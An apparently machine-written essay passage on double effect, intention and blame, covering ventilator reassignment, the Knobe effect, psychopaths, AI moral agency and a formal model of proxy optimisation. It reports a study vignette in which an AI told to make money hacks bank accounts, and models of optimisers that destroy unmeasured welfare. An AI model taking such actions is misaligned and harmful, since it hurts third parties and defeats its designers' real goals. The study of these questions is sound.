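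Quinn meant his proposal to make a solution unnecessary. The terror bomber harms civilians by deliberately involving them in an explosion, because their involvement will frighten the enemy. That is enough for direct agency, whether or not the bomber intends their deaths. The Guinea Pig doctors' agency is also direct, even though they could say with some justification that they never intended anybody to get worse.

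### Counterexamples and repairs

Fischer and his co-authors argue that Quinn's definition sorts cases wrongly. In one example, Jack wants to be alone with Mary in the library, so he tricks Sam into driving to a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing in the area and foresees that one of them will kill Sam, and one does. Quinn's definition counts this as direct agency, because Jack deliberately involves Sam in something that serves his purpose and Sam dies as a result. But Sam's death doesn't help Jack, who seems more like a pilot bombing a factory near some houses than like a terror bomber.

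Quinn could reply that the harm must come from the same aspect of Sam's involvement that is useful to Jack. Sam's absence from the library is useful, and the crash is incidental to it. But the terror bomber can then say that he only needs the civilians to seem dead and that their actual deaths are incidental, which brings back the question of closeness.

The definition also depends on how things turn out. A terror bomber aims at a school, misses and hits a hospital. What the bomber intended for the schoolchildren never happened, so it didn't contribute to any harm, and the agency comes out as indirect. Three stories about a bomb in a library make the same kind of trouble:

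- We ask Mary, who knows nothing about the bomb, to carry away the box that contains it. It kills her and the valuable books survive. This is direct agency.
- We ask Mary to put the books in a steel case, foreseeing that the bomb will probably kill her. She forgets her instructions, carries the bomb away instead and dies. This is indirect, because she never did what we intended.
- We move the bomb from the books to the table where Mary is working, and leave her there. This is indirect, because her presence is no use to us.

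On Quinn's account, our conduct should be easier to justify in the second and third stories than in the first. Fischer and his co-authors find that implausible. They add that our treatment of Mary in the third story is so objectionable partly because her death serves no purpose.

Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless offer a more careful version of Quinn's doctrine in *Three Cheers for Double Effect*. They compare direct and indirect agency only when some people must be harmed to achieve a good, no lesser harm would do, the agent foresees the harm, and everything else is equal. These conditions would rule out all three library stories, because we could have sent a robot to fetch the bomb, or told Mary to leave. They would also rule out Jack's trick, since he could have sent Sam somewhere safer. Quinn's hospital cases still meet the conditions, as long as the shortage forces the doctors to leave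 someone untreated.

One of the counterexamples seems to survive. A bomber knows that turning the plane towards a city will create an optical illusion that convinces the enemy the city is already in ruins. The turn also starts an unstoppable automatic process that releases the bombs. The bomber foresees the unavoidable harm but needs nothing to happen to the civilians, so the agency is indirect. Fischer and his co-authors think that killing the civilians is as hard to justify as it would be if the explosions had convinced the enemy. A defender of Quinn could accept the classification and say that these deaths are a side effect, like those near a bombed munitions factory.

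McMahan repairs the definition differently, by looking at what the agent intends and believes instead of what happens. On this account, agency is potentially harmful and direct if the agent means to affect or involve someone, and strictly intends an effect on them that

1. is itself bad for them;
2. is, as the agent believes, bad for them under another description; or
3. is, as the agent believes, enough in the circumstances to cause them significant harm or a high probability of it.

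The bomber who misses the school is now a direct agent, and so are we when Mary forgets her instructions. The Guinea Pig doctors are also direct agents under the third clause, since they intend their patients to go untreated and believe that this will seriously harm them. McMahan lists factors that can cancel the objection, including the victim's consent or guilt and a duty to do what the agent asks, such as jury service.

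The repair removes Quinn's requirement that the act violate a right. This matters for rationing because it is unclear whether people who need scarce treatment have a right to it. Quinn presumes that his patients have some positive right to medical aid. McMahan argues that need alone gives them no special claim on resources that would do more good elsewhere. If McMahan is right, Quinn's own doctrine provides no objection to Guinea Pig.

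McMahan imagines a passer-by who could save an accident victim at a one-in-ten-thousand risk of catching a fatal disease. The passer-by is willing to take the risk, but then notices the victim's organ donor card and remembers two friends who need transplants. McMahan thinks that holding back for fear of infection would have violated no right. The victim had no right to be saved in either case, but letting the victim die for the organs is still especially objectionable.

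### Does a bad intention make the act wrong?

Thomson and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon reject the assumption behind all these repairs. Cavanaugh (2014) reports their arguments and then replies to them in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*. Thomson holds that whether someone may do a thing is a different question from whether doing it shows them to be a bad person. Scanlon thinks that we can use a moral principle to decide what to do or to criticise how somebody decided, and that an agent's intentions usually matter only for the criticism.

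Scanlon describes a woman who could rescue someone she hates. She would happily watch him die, but his heir is her political opponent and would spend the inheritance on the campaign. So she saves him. Her reason is bad, and she can't simply choose to have a better one. She can choose only whether to rescue him, and it would be absurd to tell her not to. Scanlon concludes that the rescue is permissible and that we should blame her for her reason.

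Cavanaugh replies that we shouldn't set the standard for acts by what morally incompetent agents can manage, and that double effect normally deals with optional acts, whereas this rescue is obligatory. The second point is a good one, because a supporter of the doctrine can tell the woman that she must carry out the rescue and still say that a bad aim rules out an optional act.

Cavanaugh also imagines Robynne Hood, who can act for the good reason of helping the poor only by stealing. Cavanaugh argues that, by Scanlon's logic, telling her not to steal would mean telling her not to be a good agent. But Scanlon could accept this, because permissibility concerns the choice of whether to steal, and Robynne can make that choice.

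Other objections also favour keeping the two questions apart. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, challenges Quinn's idea that the fault lies in an attitude towards the victims. In the paper's example, a surgeon would gladly cut up one patient to save five, but refrains because he wants a promotion and a senior colleague would disapprove. His restraint comes partly from seeing the patient as available for use. If acting on that attitude makes an act wrong, he acts wrongly by leaving the patient alone. Reibetanz concludes that Quinn's rationale may work as a test of character but not as a test of acts.

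Walen (2004), in *Permissibly Encouraging the Impermissible*, raises another difficulty for theories that judge an act by the agent's intentions. It is wrong to encourage impermissible acts, yet we may encourage some acts that such a theory would condemn. For example, we could urge a hospital to treat the easily cured first without asking whether its director wants the others dead.

Moschella gives a reason for treating intended harm differently that doesn't depend on Quinn's idea of use. Time and resources are scarce, so every choice damages some good we could have served instead. We therefore couldn't obey a rule against causing any harm as a side effect, but we can always obey a rule against intending harm, because we can refrain from choosing harm as an end or a means. This explains why an absolute ban could cover only intended harm. It doesn't show that there should be one, and it offers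 less support to Quinn, whose doctrine lets a large enough benefit justify direct agency.

Moschella's test case is like Thomson's bystander at the switch, except that the one person on the other track is a politician with harmful policies. On Moschella's view, turning the tram is right if the person at the switch only wants to save the five, and wrong if they also intend the politician's death as a way of ending the policies. Thomson and Scanlon can ask what a person with the second aim should do instead, since leaving the switch alone would result in five deaths instead of one.

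McMahan gives an example in which nobody else's life is at stake. You ask your rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up your car windows, at a one-in-a-million risk from lightning. You might want to keep the seats dry, or you might hope to inherit. McMahan thinks the second motive entirely changes the morality of the request, although an onlooker would hear the same words in both cases.

The disagreement narrows when an aim governs a series of choices. If you want the inheritance, you have a reason to send your uncle out in every storm, and the Guinea Pig doctors have a reason to withhold a cheap cure when one appears. Scanlon can object to each of those later choices because of its effects, and somebody deciding whether to approve the programme would want to know its aim to predict those choices.

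### Taking a ventilator from one patient for another

During the COVID-19 pandemic, hospitals had to plan for a shortage of ventilators. Some plans allowed doctors to take a ventilator from a patient who wasn't improving and give it to someone with a better chance of survival, even though the first patient would probably die without it.

When doctors refuse a ventilator to a new arrival because other patients are using them all, their agency is indirect, as in Direction of Resources, because they need nothing from the person they turn away. Taking a ventilator from someone already on it is harder to classify. The doctors need this patient to come off the machine, but they don't need the patient to die and would be delighted if the patient kept breathing without help. Taking the ventilator still looks like elimination, since the patient is in the way. But the doctors could use Quinn's argument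 about the hostages and say that they would have connected the new patient to the same ventilator if nobody had been using it.

That argument seems weaker here. A driver can reach the criminal without doing anything further to the hostages, while the doctors have to disconnect the first patient as a step in their plan. This is direct agency under McMahan's third clause, because the doctors intend to disconnect the patient and believe that this will be enough to cause death. So on this version of the doctrine, taking a ventilator away is harder to justify than withholding one, even if both patients have the same chance of survival.

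Consent could remove the objection. A hospital might tell patients on admission that it will review their progress and may reassign the ventilator. But a patient who can't breathe has little real choice but to accept those terms.

On Quinn's version, it also matters whether taking the ventilator violates a right. A patient who brought a ventilator from home has a strong claim to keep it, while someone using the hospital's machine has a weaker claim, particularly if the hospital never promised to continue the treatment. If there is no right to continued use, Quinn's doctrine gives no additional reason against reassigning the machine, and the decision depends on fairness and the patients' chances.

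Suppose a doctor dislikes the first patient and is pleased to have an excuse to disconnect them. Scanlon would say that this doesn't affect whether the transfer is permissible, as long as the second patient has the better claim. The dislike would still be a good reason to have somebody else choose, because it could influence the doctor's estimate of who will survive.

An allocation program's objective can reward removing patients, even though the program can't dislike anyone. If the program scores the hospital on how many lives it saves, it will reassign a ventilator only when the new patient has better prospects. If it scores the hospital on how quickly beds become free, a patient who recovers slowly lowers the score by staying alive. Both programs might take the ventilator from the same patient. If a spare machine arrived an hour later and that patient was still alive, the program that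 counts lives would assign it to them, while the one that counts free beds could score higher by leaving it in storage.

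## Whether not caring is itself blameworthy: the company chairman and the psychopath

The scheduling program gives no weight to the lives of the clinic's patients, but it does not aim to kill them. Most people seem to think that if a human operator made the same allocation with the same lack of concern, that would be enough to blame them for the deaths. Experiments suggest that many would also say the operator caused the deaths intentionally.

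### Knobe's chairman

In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about a company chairman. In the harm story, a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The help story is the same, except that "help" replaces "harm".

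Of the people who read the harm story, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the help story said he helped it intentionally. Knobe then tried a military version on 42 other people. A lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill sends a squad there, knowing that the order will move the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire in one story and out of it in the other. In the first story, 77% said he put the soldiers in the line of fire intentionally, while in the second, 30% said he took them out of it intentionally. Across both experiments, blame for the harm averaged 4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6, while praise for the help averaged 1.4.

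The result is puzzling because the chairman's state of mind seems the same in both stories. He foresees the effect on the environment and gives it no weight.

Later researchers found the same asymmetry, now called the Knobe effect, in several languages and in children. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, gave the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. They found that 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional, a wider gap than in nearly all earlier studies. The gap was about 11 percentage points wider among managers than among other people, and about 20 points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among native Germans. The researchers had no firm predictions about such differences and regard them as leads for further work.

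In the German study, 110 people who read the harm story denied that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Their blame still averaged 3.7 on a scale from 1 (none) to 6 (the most severe). So although most people who blame the chairman call the harm intentional, some blame him without calling it that.

### What people mean by "intentionally"

Knobe takes the asymmetry to show that the ordinary concept of intentional action is partly moral. Mark Alicke and Thomas Nadelhoffer think instead that people mistakenly call the harm intentional because they want to blame the chairman. Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman suggest that people don't literally believe he harmed the environment intentionally, but say he did because denying it would sound like excusing him.

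If Adams and Steadman are right, the effect should disappear once people can condemn the chairman without calling the harm intentional. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood tested this in 2021. They asked readers of the harm story to rate a statement that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly and should be blamed for it. Readers agreed with this about as much as readers of the help story agreed that he didn't help intentionally. Lindauer and Southwood concluded that they had cancelled the effect.

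Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, suspected that people had accepted the long statement because of its second half. They asked 67 readers of the harm story to rank four statements, which combined "intentionally" or "not intentionally" with blame or no blame. About 52% ranked "intentionally, and to blame" first, and 21% chose "not intentionally, but to blame". Since both statements condemn the chairman, a wish to condemn him can't explain the preference. Adams and Steadman's explanation also predicts more agreement with "intentionally" when people have no other way to condemn him, but in a further study with 250 people, ratings of each statement were much the same whether people saw it alone or next to the other three. Both results count against the explanation, though the samples were small and the participants had answered an advertisement for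 a free personality test.

Lymer and Blomberg argue in *Experimental philosophy, ethnomethodology, and intentional action* that the story people read differs significantly from Knobe's abstract description of it. Knobe describes a chairman who foresees an effect and doesn't care about it. In the story, a colleague mentions the harm and the chairman brushes the remark aside, so some readers may be reacting to his reply as well as to his indifference.

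Whichever explanation is right, we can't infer from someone calling a harm intentional that they suspect malice. The chairman says he only wants profit, and people still call the damage intentional.

The chairman gives the environment zero weight in both stories, yet this can earn him blame in one and no praise in the other. The environmental harm was a reason to reject the harmful programme, and ignoring it counts against him. He would have started the helpful programme for the money alone, so the benefit is no evidence of anything good about him.

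### Boards, robots and AI agents

Companies usually make such decisions collectively. Michael and Szigeti (2018), in *The Group Knobe Effect*, replaced the chairman with a board and found a similar gap. They then wrote a version in which every member personally opposes the programme and tries to stop it, but the board approves it in the interests of the company and its shareholders. About three-quarters of readers still said the board harmed the environment intentionally.

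| Who acts in the story | Called the harm intentional | Called the help intentional |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman, Manhattan | 82% | 23% |
| Lieutenant, Manhattan | 77% | 30% |
| Chairman, Germany | 90.5% | 7.5% |
| Board that says it doesn't care | 96.8% | 20.6% |
| Board whose members all oppose the programme | 75.9% | 22.9% |

In the last version, no single person is indifferent in the way the chairman is. If readers are right to blame the board, the disregard must lie in how the board reaches decisions, or in the members' willingness to put shareholders first.

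Results for robots are less consistent. *You Did That on Purpose!* found the Knobe effect for a human and an android, but not for a less human-like humanoid robot. *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* found no overall difference in how intentional people rated the behaviour of a robot and a human, but in three of four cases, people rated bad behaviour as more intentional when the robot did it. If a robot's looks affect these judgements, the judgements are a poor guide to whether it is indifferent or malicious, because a human-like face doesn't show how much weight the robot's program gives to anybody's welfare.

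*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) asked 513 people about "Jarvis", who uses a new fertiliser that may pollute the local groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the danger or didn't. In some versions a dry season left many people ill, while in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody suffered. Participants thought the action equally wrong whoever did it, and what Jarvis knew affected their answers much more than anything else. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the human or the company in most versions.

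Participants also rated whether Jarvis wanted to pollute the groundwater. Average agreement stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when Jarvis knew about the danger. People can therefore blame an agent for knowingly taking a risk without thinking it wanted the harm.

The robot that knew about the danger got less blame when people fell ill than when rain kept them from falling ill. Stuart and Kneer hypothesise that people are less willing to blame the robot when there are real victims, because doing so might leave no responsible human to answer for the harm.

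Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that people can blame a machine more than its user. In their story, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system decides to hack into bank accounts. Participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 out of 100 and the user 45. When the user ordered the hacking, the ratings were 47 for the AI and 87 for the user. In another experiment, the AI and the human swapped roles, and participants saw the human as more of a cause than the AI even when the two did the same thing. In the hacking story, the AI harms the account holders as a means of making money, so we can't infer from these ratings how people would judge an AI that was merely indifferent.

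*The AI Double Standard* (2024) found a similar pattern when it measured how capable of wrongdoing people considered an agent to be. An immoral act raised the average rating from 2.63 to 4.53 for a chatbot, and from 2.67 to 5.30 for a human.

Language models also show the Knobe effect when they judge whether a side effect was intentional. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested three open models on 80 stories with good or bad side effects. The models hardly showed the effect after their initial training on text, but showed it clearly after further training to follow instructions. When the researchers copied the activity of a single layer from the earlier version of a model into the later one, the effect disappeared. Anyone who asks such a model whether a harm was intentional may therefore get an answer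 that depends on how bad the harm was.

### Ill will and the lack of good will

These experiments show how people judge, but people might be wrong to blame the chairman. A common defence of blaming him starts from *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), a lecture by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. Strawson points out that if someone treads on my hand, it may hurt just as much whether they did it by accident, out of contemptuous disregard or from a wish to injure me, but I will resent it much more if it wasn't an accident. On this account, resentment is a reaction to the quality of another person's will towards us. We expect some goodwill from the people we deal with, and both malice and indifference fall short of that.

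Strawson describes two ways of answering a complaint. One is to say that the person didn't know or was pushed, so the act didn't show the attitude it seemed to show. The other is to say that the person is a small child or is seriously mentally ill. We then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude: we stop seeing them as someone to resent and think about how to manage, treat or train them.

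In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), Nomy Arpaly argues that people deserve blame for a wrong act when it comes from ill will or from a lack of good will. Good will means responding to the considerations that make acts right, whether or not the person thinks of them as moral. Someone who is drawn to what makes an act wrong, such as a victim's pain, has ill will, while someone who is unmoved by it lacks good will. Ill will corresponds to malice, and a lack of good will to indifference or to a positive weight that is much too small. The chairman is blameworthy on this account even though he bears the environment no malice.

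A lack of good will justifies blame for an act only if it explains the act. An operator might cut power to the clinic because a clerk recorded it as a warehouse. If the operator cares a great deal about patients, the mistake reveals no fault in the operator's will. But the operator might have heard that some of the records were wrong and never checked them, because it didn't matter to them who lost power. The operator doesn't know about the harm in either case, but in the second that ignorance results from not caring.

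Arpaly also explains why we don't blame a dog that chews up something of great sentimental value. A dog can't recognise the reasons against doing this, so its behaviour shows no lack of good will, although it shows no good will either. Failing to care must therefore differ from being unable to care, and philosophers often use the example of psychopaths to work out how.

### Can a psychopath show disregard?

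A psychopath, in the clinical sense, persistently lacks empathy and remorse, and often lies, manipulates people and acts on impulse. Psychopaths aren't usually deluded, and those who attack someone generally know that it will hurt. Philosophers dispute whether they can grasp why the hurt matters, and whether we can fully blame them if they can't.

Neil Levy argues that we can't fully blame psychopaths. His paper *The Responsibility of the Psychopath Revisited* (2007) relies on studies of how people distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Most people, including young children, say that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas talking in class would be fine with permission. In James Blair's experiments in the 1990s, psychopathic offenders didn't make this distinction. Levy infers that they know society forbids violence but see this as just another rule,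 like a rule about parking, and so lack the moral knowledge that full blame requires.

The evidence for this has since weakened. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a new version of the test. It forced them to choose between the two kinds of rule, so they couldn't make a good impression by calling everything seriously wrong. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how well they did.

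Levy's later paper *Psychopaths and Blame* (2014) doesn't depend on whether psychopaths can pass the test. It argues that somebody can learn what morality requires without appreciating what it means to cause another person distress, and that their violations then express something less serious than other people's do. Levy adds that psychopaths are bad at imagining themselves in the past and the future, so they don't understand what makes a person's life valuable and can't intend the kind of harm that only a person can suffer. We might compare them to a vandal who slashes a masterpiece in the belief that it is a cheap print, except that a psychopath may know perfectly well that the victim will suffer and die. Knowing that seems to be enough to treat the victim with contempt.

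David Shoemaker reaches a similar conclusion by dividing responsibility into three kinds, based on an agent's character, judgement and regard for others. He thinks an agent can be responsible in one of these ways but not another. A psychopath may have a cruel character, which we can condemn. But resentment is a response to poor regard, and Shoemaker argues that it makes sense only towards someone capable of regard. In a 2011 paper, he imagines aliens who come to live among us and think it immoral to walk on grass, because of what this does to the grass. We could learn to obey their rule, but we couldn't see the grass as giving us a reason. If one of us walked on it anyway, the aliens' resentment would seem misplaced. Shoemaker thinks psychopaths relate to our moral demands in the same way.

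The comparison may be persuasive partly because grass doesn't feel anything. We walk on it because we believe, presumably correctly, that it has no interests to disregard. But psychopaths know that their victims are in pain, and they usually object to being hurt themselves.

Matthew Talbert argues in *Blame and Responsiveness to Moral Reasons* (2008) that this is enough for blame, because blame responds to the attitudes and commitments that an act expresses. He thinks people who are blind to morality can still have such attitudes, as long as they can make judgements about other kinds of reasons. A mugger of this sort treats your money as a good reason to attack you, and your fear as no reason to stop. T. M. Scanlon says much the same in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Unlike an avalanche, a rational being who can't see the force of moral reasons can still understand that an act will injure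 someone and judge that this is no reason against it.

R. Jay Wallace makes the main objection to this view in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994). He thinks that blaming people means holding them to a demand, which is unfair if they lack the power to grasp moral reasons and act on them. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon describes blame as changing how we relate to someone, for example by no longer trusting them, because of what their attitudes mean for our relationship. He can therefore reply that blame, unlike a penalty, doesn't require that people had a fair chance to avoid it. We don't owe anyone our trust just because they can't help being untrustworthy. The reply works well for trust, but it seems weaker for resentment and for the hardship that usually comes with blame.

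In *The Trouble with Psychopaths* (2011), Gary Watson partly agrees with each side. He thinks psychopaths can be truly malicious, and that we misdescribe them if we treat them as mere hazards, like storms or wild animals. Their cruelty is their own, and we may call it vicious. But holding people accountable means demanding that they recognise our claims on them, and Watson thinks psychopaths cannot do this. Talbert answers that blame can be a protest. Someone robbed by a psychopath can reject the idea that their fear doesn't matter, even if the robber will never understand the complaint. Watson could accept the protest and still deny that it holds the robber accountable.

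Not being able to care seems a better excuse for indifference than for malice. To enjoy somebody's pain, a person has to notice it and see it as pain, so malice is plainly about the victim. Indifference is only an absence of concern, and in somebody who never had the capacity for concern, it starts to look like a dog's indifference. Scanlon and Talbert hold that a psychopath differs from a dog because the psychopath judges that the victim's pain is no reason to act differently.

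Suppose a psychopath wrote the scheduler's scoring rule. They knew that the clinic would lose power and left the patients out of the score because the deaths meant nothing to them. Scanlon and Talbert would blame them for the deaths. Levy would blame them less than he would blame someone who understood what a life is worth, and Watson would call them callous without expecting them to answer for it. On any of these views, the city could dismiss the psychopath, because dismissal doesn't require that they deserve blame.

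### Software without experience

Psychopaths can at least feel pain themselves, but a program may not be able to. Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that algorithms can't be moral agents because they feel nothing. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically just like one of us but has no experiences. Véliz calls algorithms moral zombies in a functional sense, because they may behave as a moral agent would without having any experiences. On her view, an agent must know from experience what pain is to understand what it means to inflict it on someone. The "values" of a program that feels nothing are items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance. Véliz concludes that beings that can't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

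If so, software can't disregard anyone in the sense that justifies resentment. Any disregard would be in the people who wrote or approved the scoring rule, as would the contempt that Anscombe condemns.

Talbert and Scanlon don't require a wrongdoer to understand why pain matters. Someone who shares their view could therefore accept much of what Véliz says about understanding and still ask whether software can judge that a harm is no reason to stop. Véliz needs the stronger claim that nothing can value or judge in the relevant way without feeling. *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* gives this claim some support by arguing that willing and intending are experiences, so anything incapable of experience can't intend as humans do. Christian List, who thinks that driverless cars have beliefs and desires, would presumably reject Véliz's claim.

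The scheduler would be a doubtful case even on List's view. Its designer decided that deaths wouldn't affect the score, and the program did not evaluate that decision. A system that could compare possible objectives, reject some and explain why would come closer to Scanlon's description of someone who judges that an injury is no reason against an action.

Some systems could follow moral rules without this kind of judgement. *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) uses the term "inhuman" for AI that learns or carries out moral principles without understanding them in anything like the way we do. Such AI would resemble the psychopath in Levy's later argument, who knows the rules but learned them in the wrong way. Greater intelligence might not help. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) discusses the orthogonality thesis,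 which holds that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. The paper notes that more capable AI systems currently tend to agree better with people's moral intuitions, but attributes this largely to deliberate safety training.

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders think that the search for an inner life is a mistake. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they count something as an agent if, at the level of detail at which we choose to describe it, it is

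1. interactive, meaning that it and its environment can act on each other;
2. autonomous, meaning that it can change its state without an outside stimulus;
3. adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which it changes state.

An agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. It needs no feelings, free will or intentions. An ordinary thermostat doesn't count as an agent, because it never changes its own rules. A scheduler that revised its rules after each outage could count as one, and its decisions about the clinic would make it a moral agent.

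Floridi and Sanders distinguish accountability, which requires only that the agent is the source of the good or evil, from responsibility, which also requires the right mental states. They don't claim that such a program would deserve blame. Their sanctions for artificial agents are modification, disconnection and deletion. Critics can object that this is just maintenance, since we also repair or demolish dangerous bridges without calling them moral agents. Separating accountability from responsibility is still useful, because an inspector can trace the deaths to the scheduler's rules and order changes to those rules without first settling whether software can feel.

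*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* goes further and argues that anything able to behave reliably according to moral norms is morally responsible. It concedes that we might see no purpose in blaming or punishing a robot that had caused a mass killing, and that we would hold the people behind it responsible where possible. But it argues that an agent can be blameworthy even when it isn't appropriate to blame it. This is true of people. A stranger may have no business reproaching me for breaking a promise to my sister, but I could still feel guilty and apologise to her. If a robot could do nothing like this, it isn't clear what it would mean to call it blameworthy. *When Doctors and AI Interact* defends the opposite position, that only humans are moral agents because moral agency depends on will and on the freedom to act otherwise.

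Blaming machines also affects how much we blame people. Soltes, a researcher, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the reasoning logs of AI agents can sometimes look like evidence of a guilty mind, but that it is far harder to say who should answer for what an agent does. *Rethinking personhood and agency* warns that people may excuse harmful results by saying "the system decided".

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving generative AI, such as a faked kidnapping. When the jurors were allowed to assign fault to the AI system, 36% did so. The researchers then explained that the system wasn't a legal person and couldn't be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. Some of the AI's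 share of the blame moved to the victim or the user in between 27% and 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on the method of counting. Many American courts reduce compensation by the victim's share of the fault, so victims could receive less money because jurors had first blamed the AI.

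## A mathematical model of an indifferent optimiser with limited resources

We can work out what an optimiser will do to people whose welfare it gives no weight, even if we don't know whether software can deserve blame. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do this by modelling a robot whose proxy objective includes only J of the L attributes that a person cares about. All L attributes draw on the same limited resources.

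Each attribute is a number, such as ad revenue or the number of living patients. Raising any attribute increases both the person's utility and the cost, and a state of the world is feasible only if its cost stays within a fixed budget. Each attribute also has a minimum. The number of living patients, for example, can't fall below zero.

The robot's proxy increases with each attribute it includes and doesn't depend on the others. The robot changes the world gradually, by any route that stays within the budget, until the proxy is as high as it can go. It is indifferent to the other attributes in the strict sense that they have zero weight in the proxy and affect its choices only through the budget they use up.

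### Why omitted attributes fall to their floors

By Theorem 1 of the paper, if the optimisation settles at a single state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible value in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the proxy includes only factory output, and the robot has settled in a state where some patients are still alive.

1. Lower the number of living patients slightly. This frees part of the budget, because every attribute costs something.
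2. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the patients.
3. Spend the freed budget on a little more factory output. The proxy rises.

So a better state was available, and the robot can't have settled at the best one. The same argument applies to any unmentioned attribute above its floor.

The proof doesn't assume hostility. The patients die because keeping them alive uses resources that the factory could use. A robot that wanted as few living patients as possible would reduce their number to the same minimum, so we can't tell from the final number whether the robot was indifferent or hostile.

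### The recommender example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality (worthwhile interactions), diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Their utility is the sum of these four attributes. The squares of the attributes can't add up to more than 100. This cap represents the limits on users' attention and screen space.

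Ad revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, which gives high diversity and well-being. As it optimises the proxy, the designers' utility first rises, then levels off and falls.

The numbers in this table are illustrative. We assume that each attribute has a floor of zero and that the proxy is the sum of the two attributes it includes.

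| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Designers' utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the designers gain from the shift too, because they had plenty of diversity and hardly any revenue. After the midpoint, they lose more than they gain from each further increase in the proxy, and they end up worse off than when they started. An engineer who watched only the proxy would see it improve throughout, from 2 to 14.1. Using a different pair of attributes as the proxy wouldn't help, since the four are interchangeable in the sums and any pair would end at 14.1.

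A system that tried to minimise the designers' utility would reduce all four attributes to zero. The indifferent system does just as much damage to diversity and well-being but leaves the designers with a lot of ad revenue. We would have to look at what happened to the attributes in the proxy to tell the two systems apart.

### When the losses must outweigh the gains

Theorem 1 doesn't show that anyone ends up worse off overall. People might care so little about an omitted attribute that losing it is a fair price. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any level we care to name, whatever route the robot takes:

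1. For every level of utility, the states that are within the budget and reach at least that level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually reach a state that is either unaffordable or worse than that level.
2. At least one unmentioned attribute has a low enough floor.

Diminishing returns can satisfy the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility added by a small increase in it, divided by the added cost. Suppose that utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that each attribute's marginal cost stays above some positive minimum. The condition then holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. For example, the first megawatt for a hospital does far more good than the hundredth, so the harm from losing each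 megawatt grows as more power is taken away.

Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the second condition may not hold. In one example, we care about happiness, x, and beauty, y. Our utility is x + y, neither attribute can fall below zero, and the budget requires that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best we can do is about 3.32 of each. If we optimise happiness alone, beauty falls to zero and happiness reaches about 4.25. Our utility falls if we started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but rises if we started with 2 of each, because beauty reaches zero before its loss outweighs the gain in happiness.

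Neth also objects to the first condition because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit, yet a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, requires that some unmentioned attribute is now above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present state. By Theorem 1, the robot ends up in one of those worse states. In the city with the clinic, Actual Balance holds if some patients are alive today and no output the factory could achieve would make up for losing them all. Most people would probably accept this without having to agree on how many widgets a life is worth.

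*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the stronger claim that, by default, strong optimisation plausibly lowers the developer's utility as the proxy rises, and could lower it without limit. Neth's point about floors is a reason to doubt that the losses could be unlimited, at least for attributes such as the number of people alive. The theorems also describe only where optimisation ends up, not how long it takes, and people might notice the damage and change the proxy first.

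The model also assumes that everything people value draws on the shared budget. But an optimiser can improve something people value by accident. A factory's waste heat might warm the houses next door, and a scheduler that ignored the residents would still keep them warm while the factory ran. Theorem 1 therefore applies only to the extent that what people value competes with the proxy for resources.

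### Ten units of power

A simpler example shows what indifference and malice have in common and where they differ. It is an illustration with invented numbers. A system has 10 units of power, and its score is

widgets + w × lives saved,

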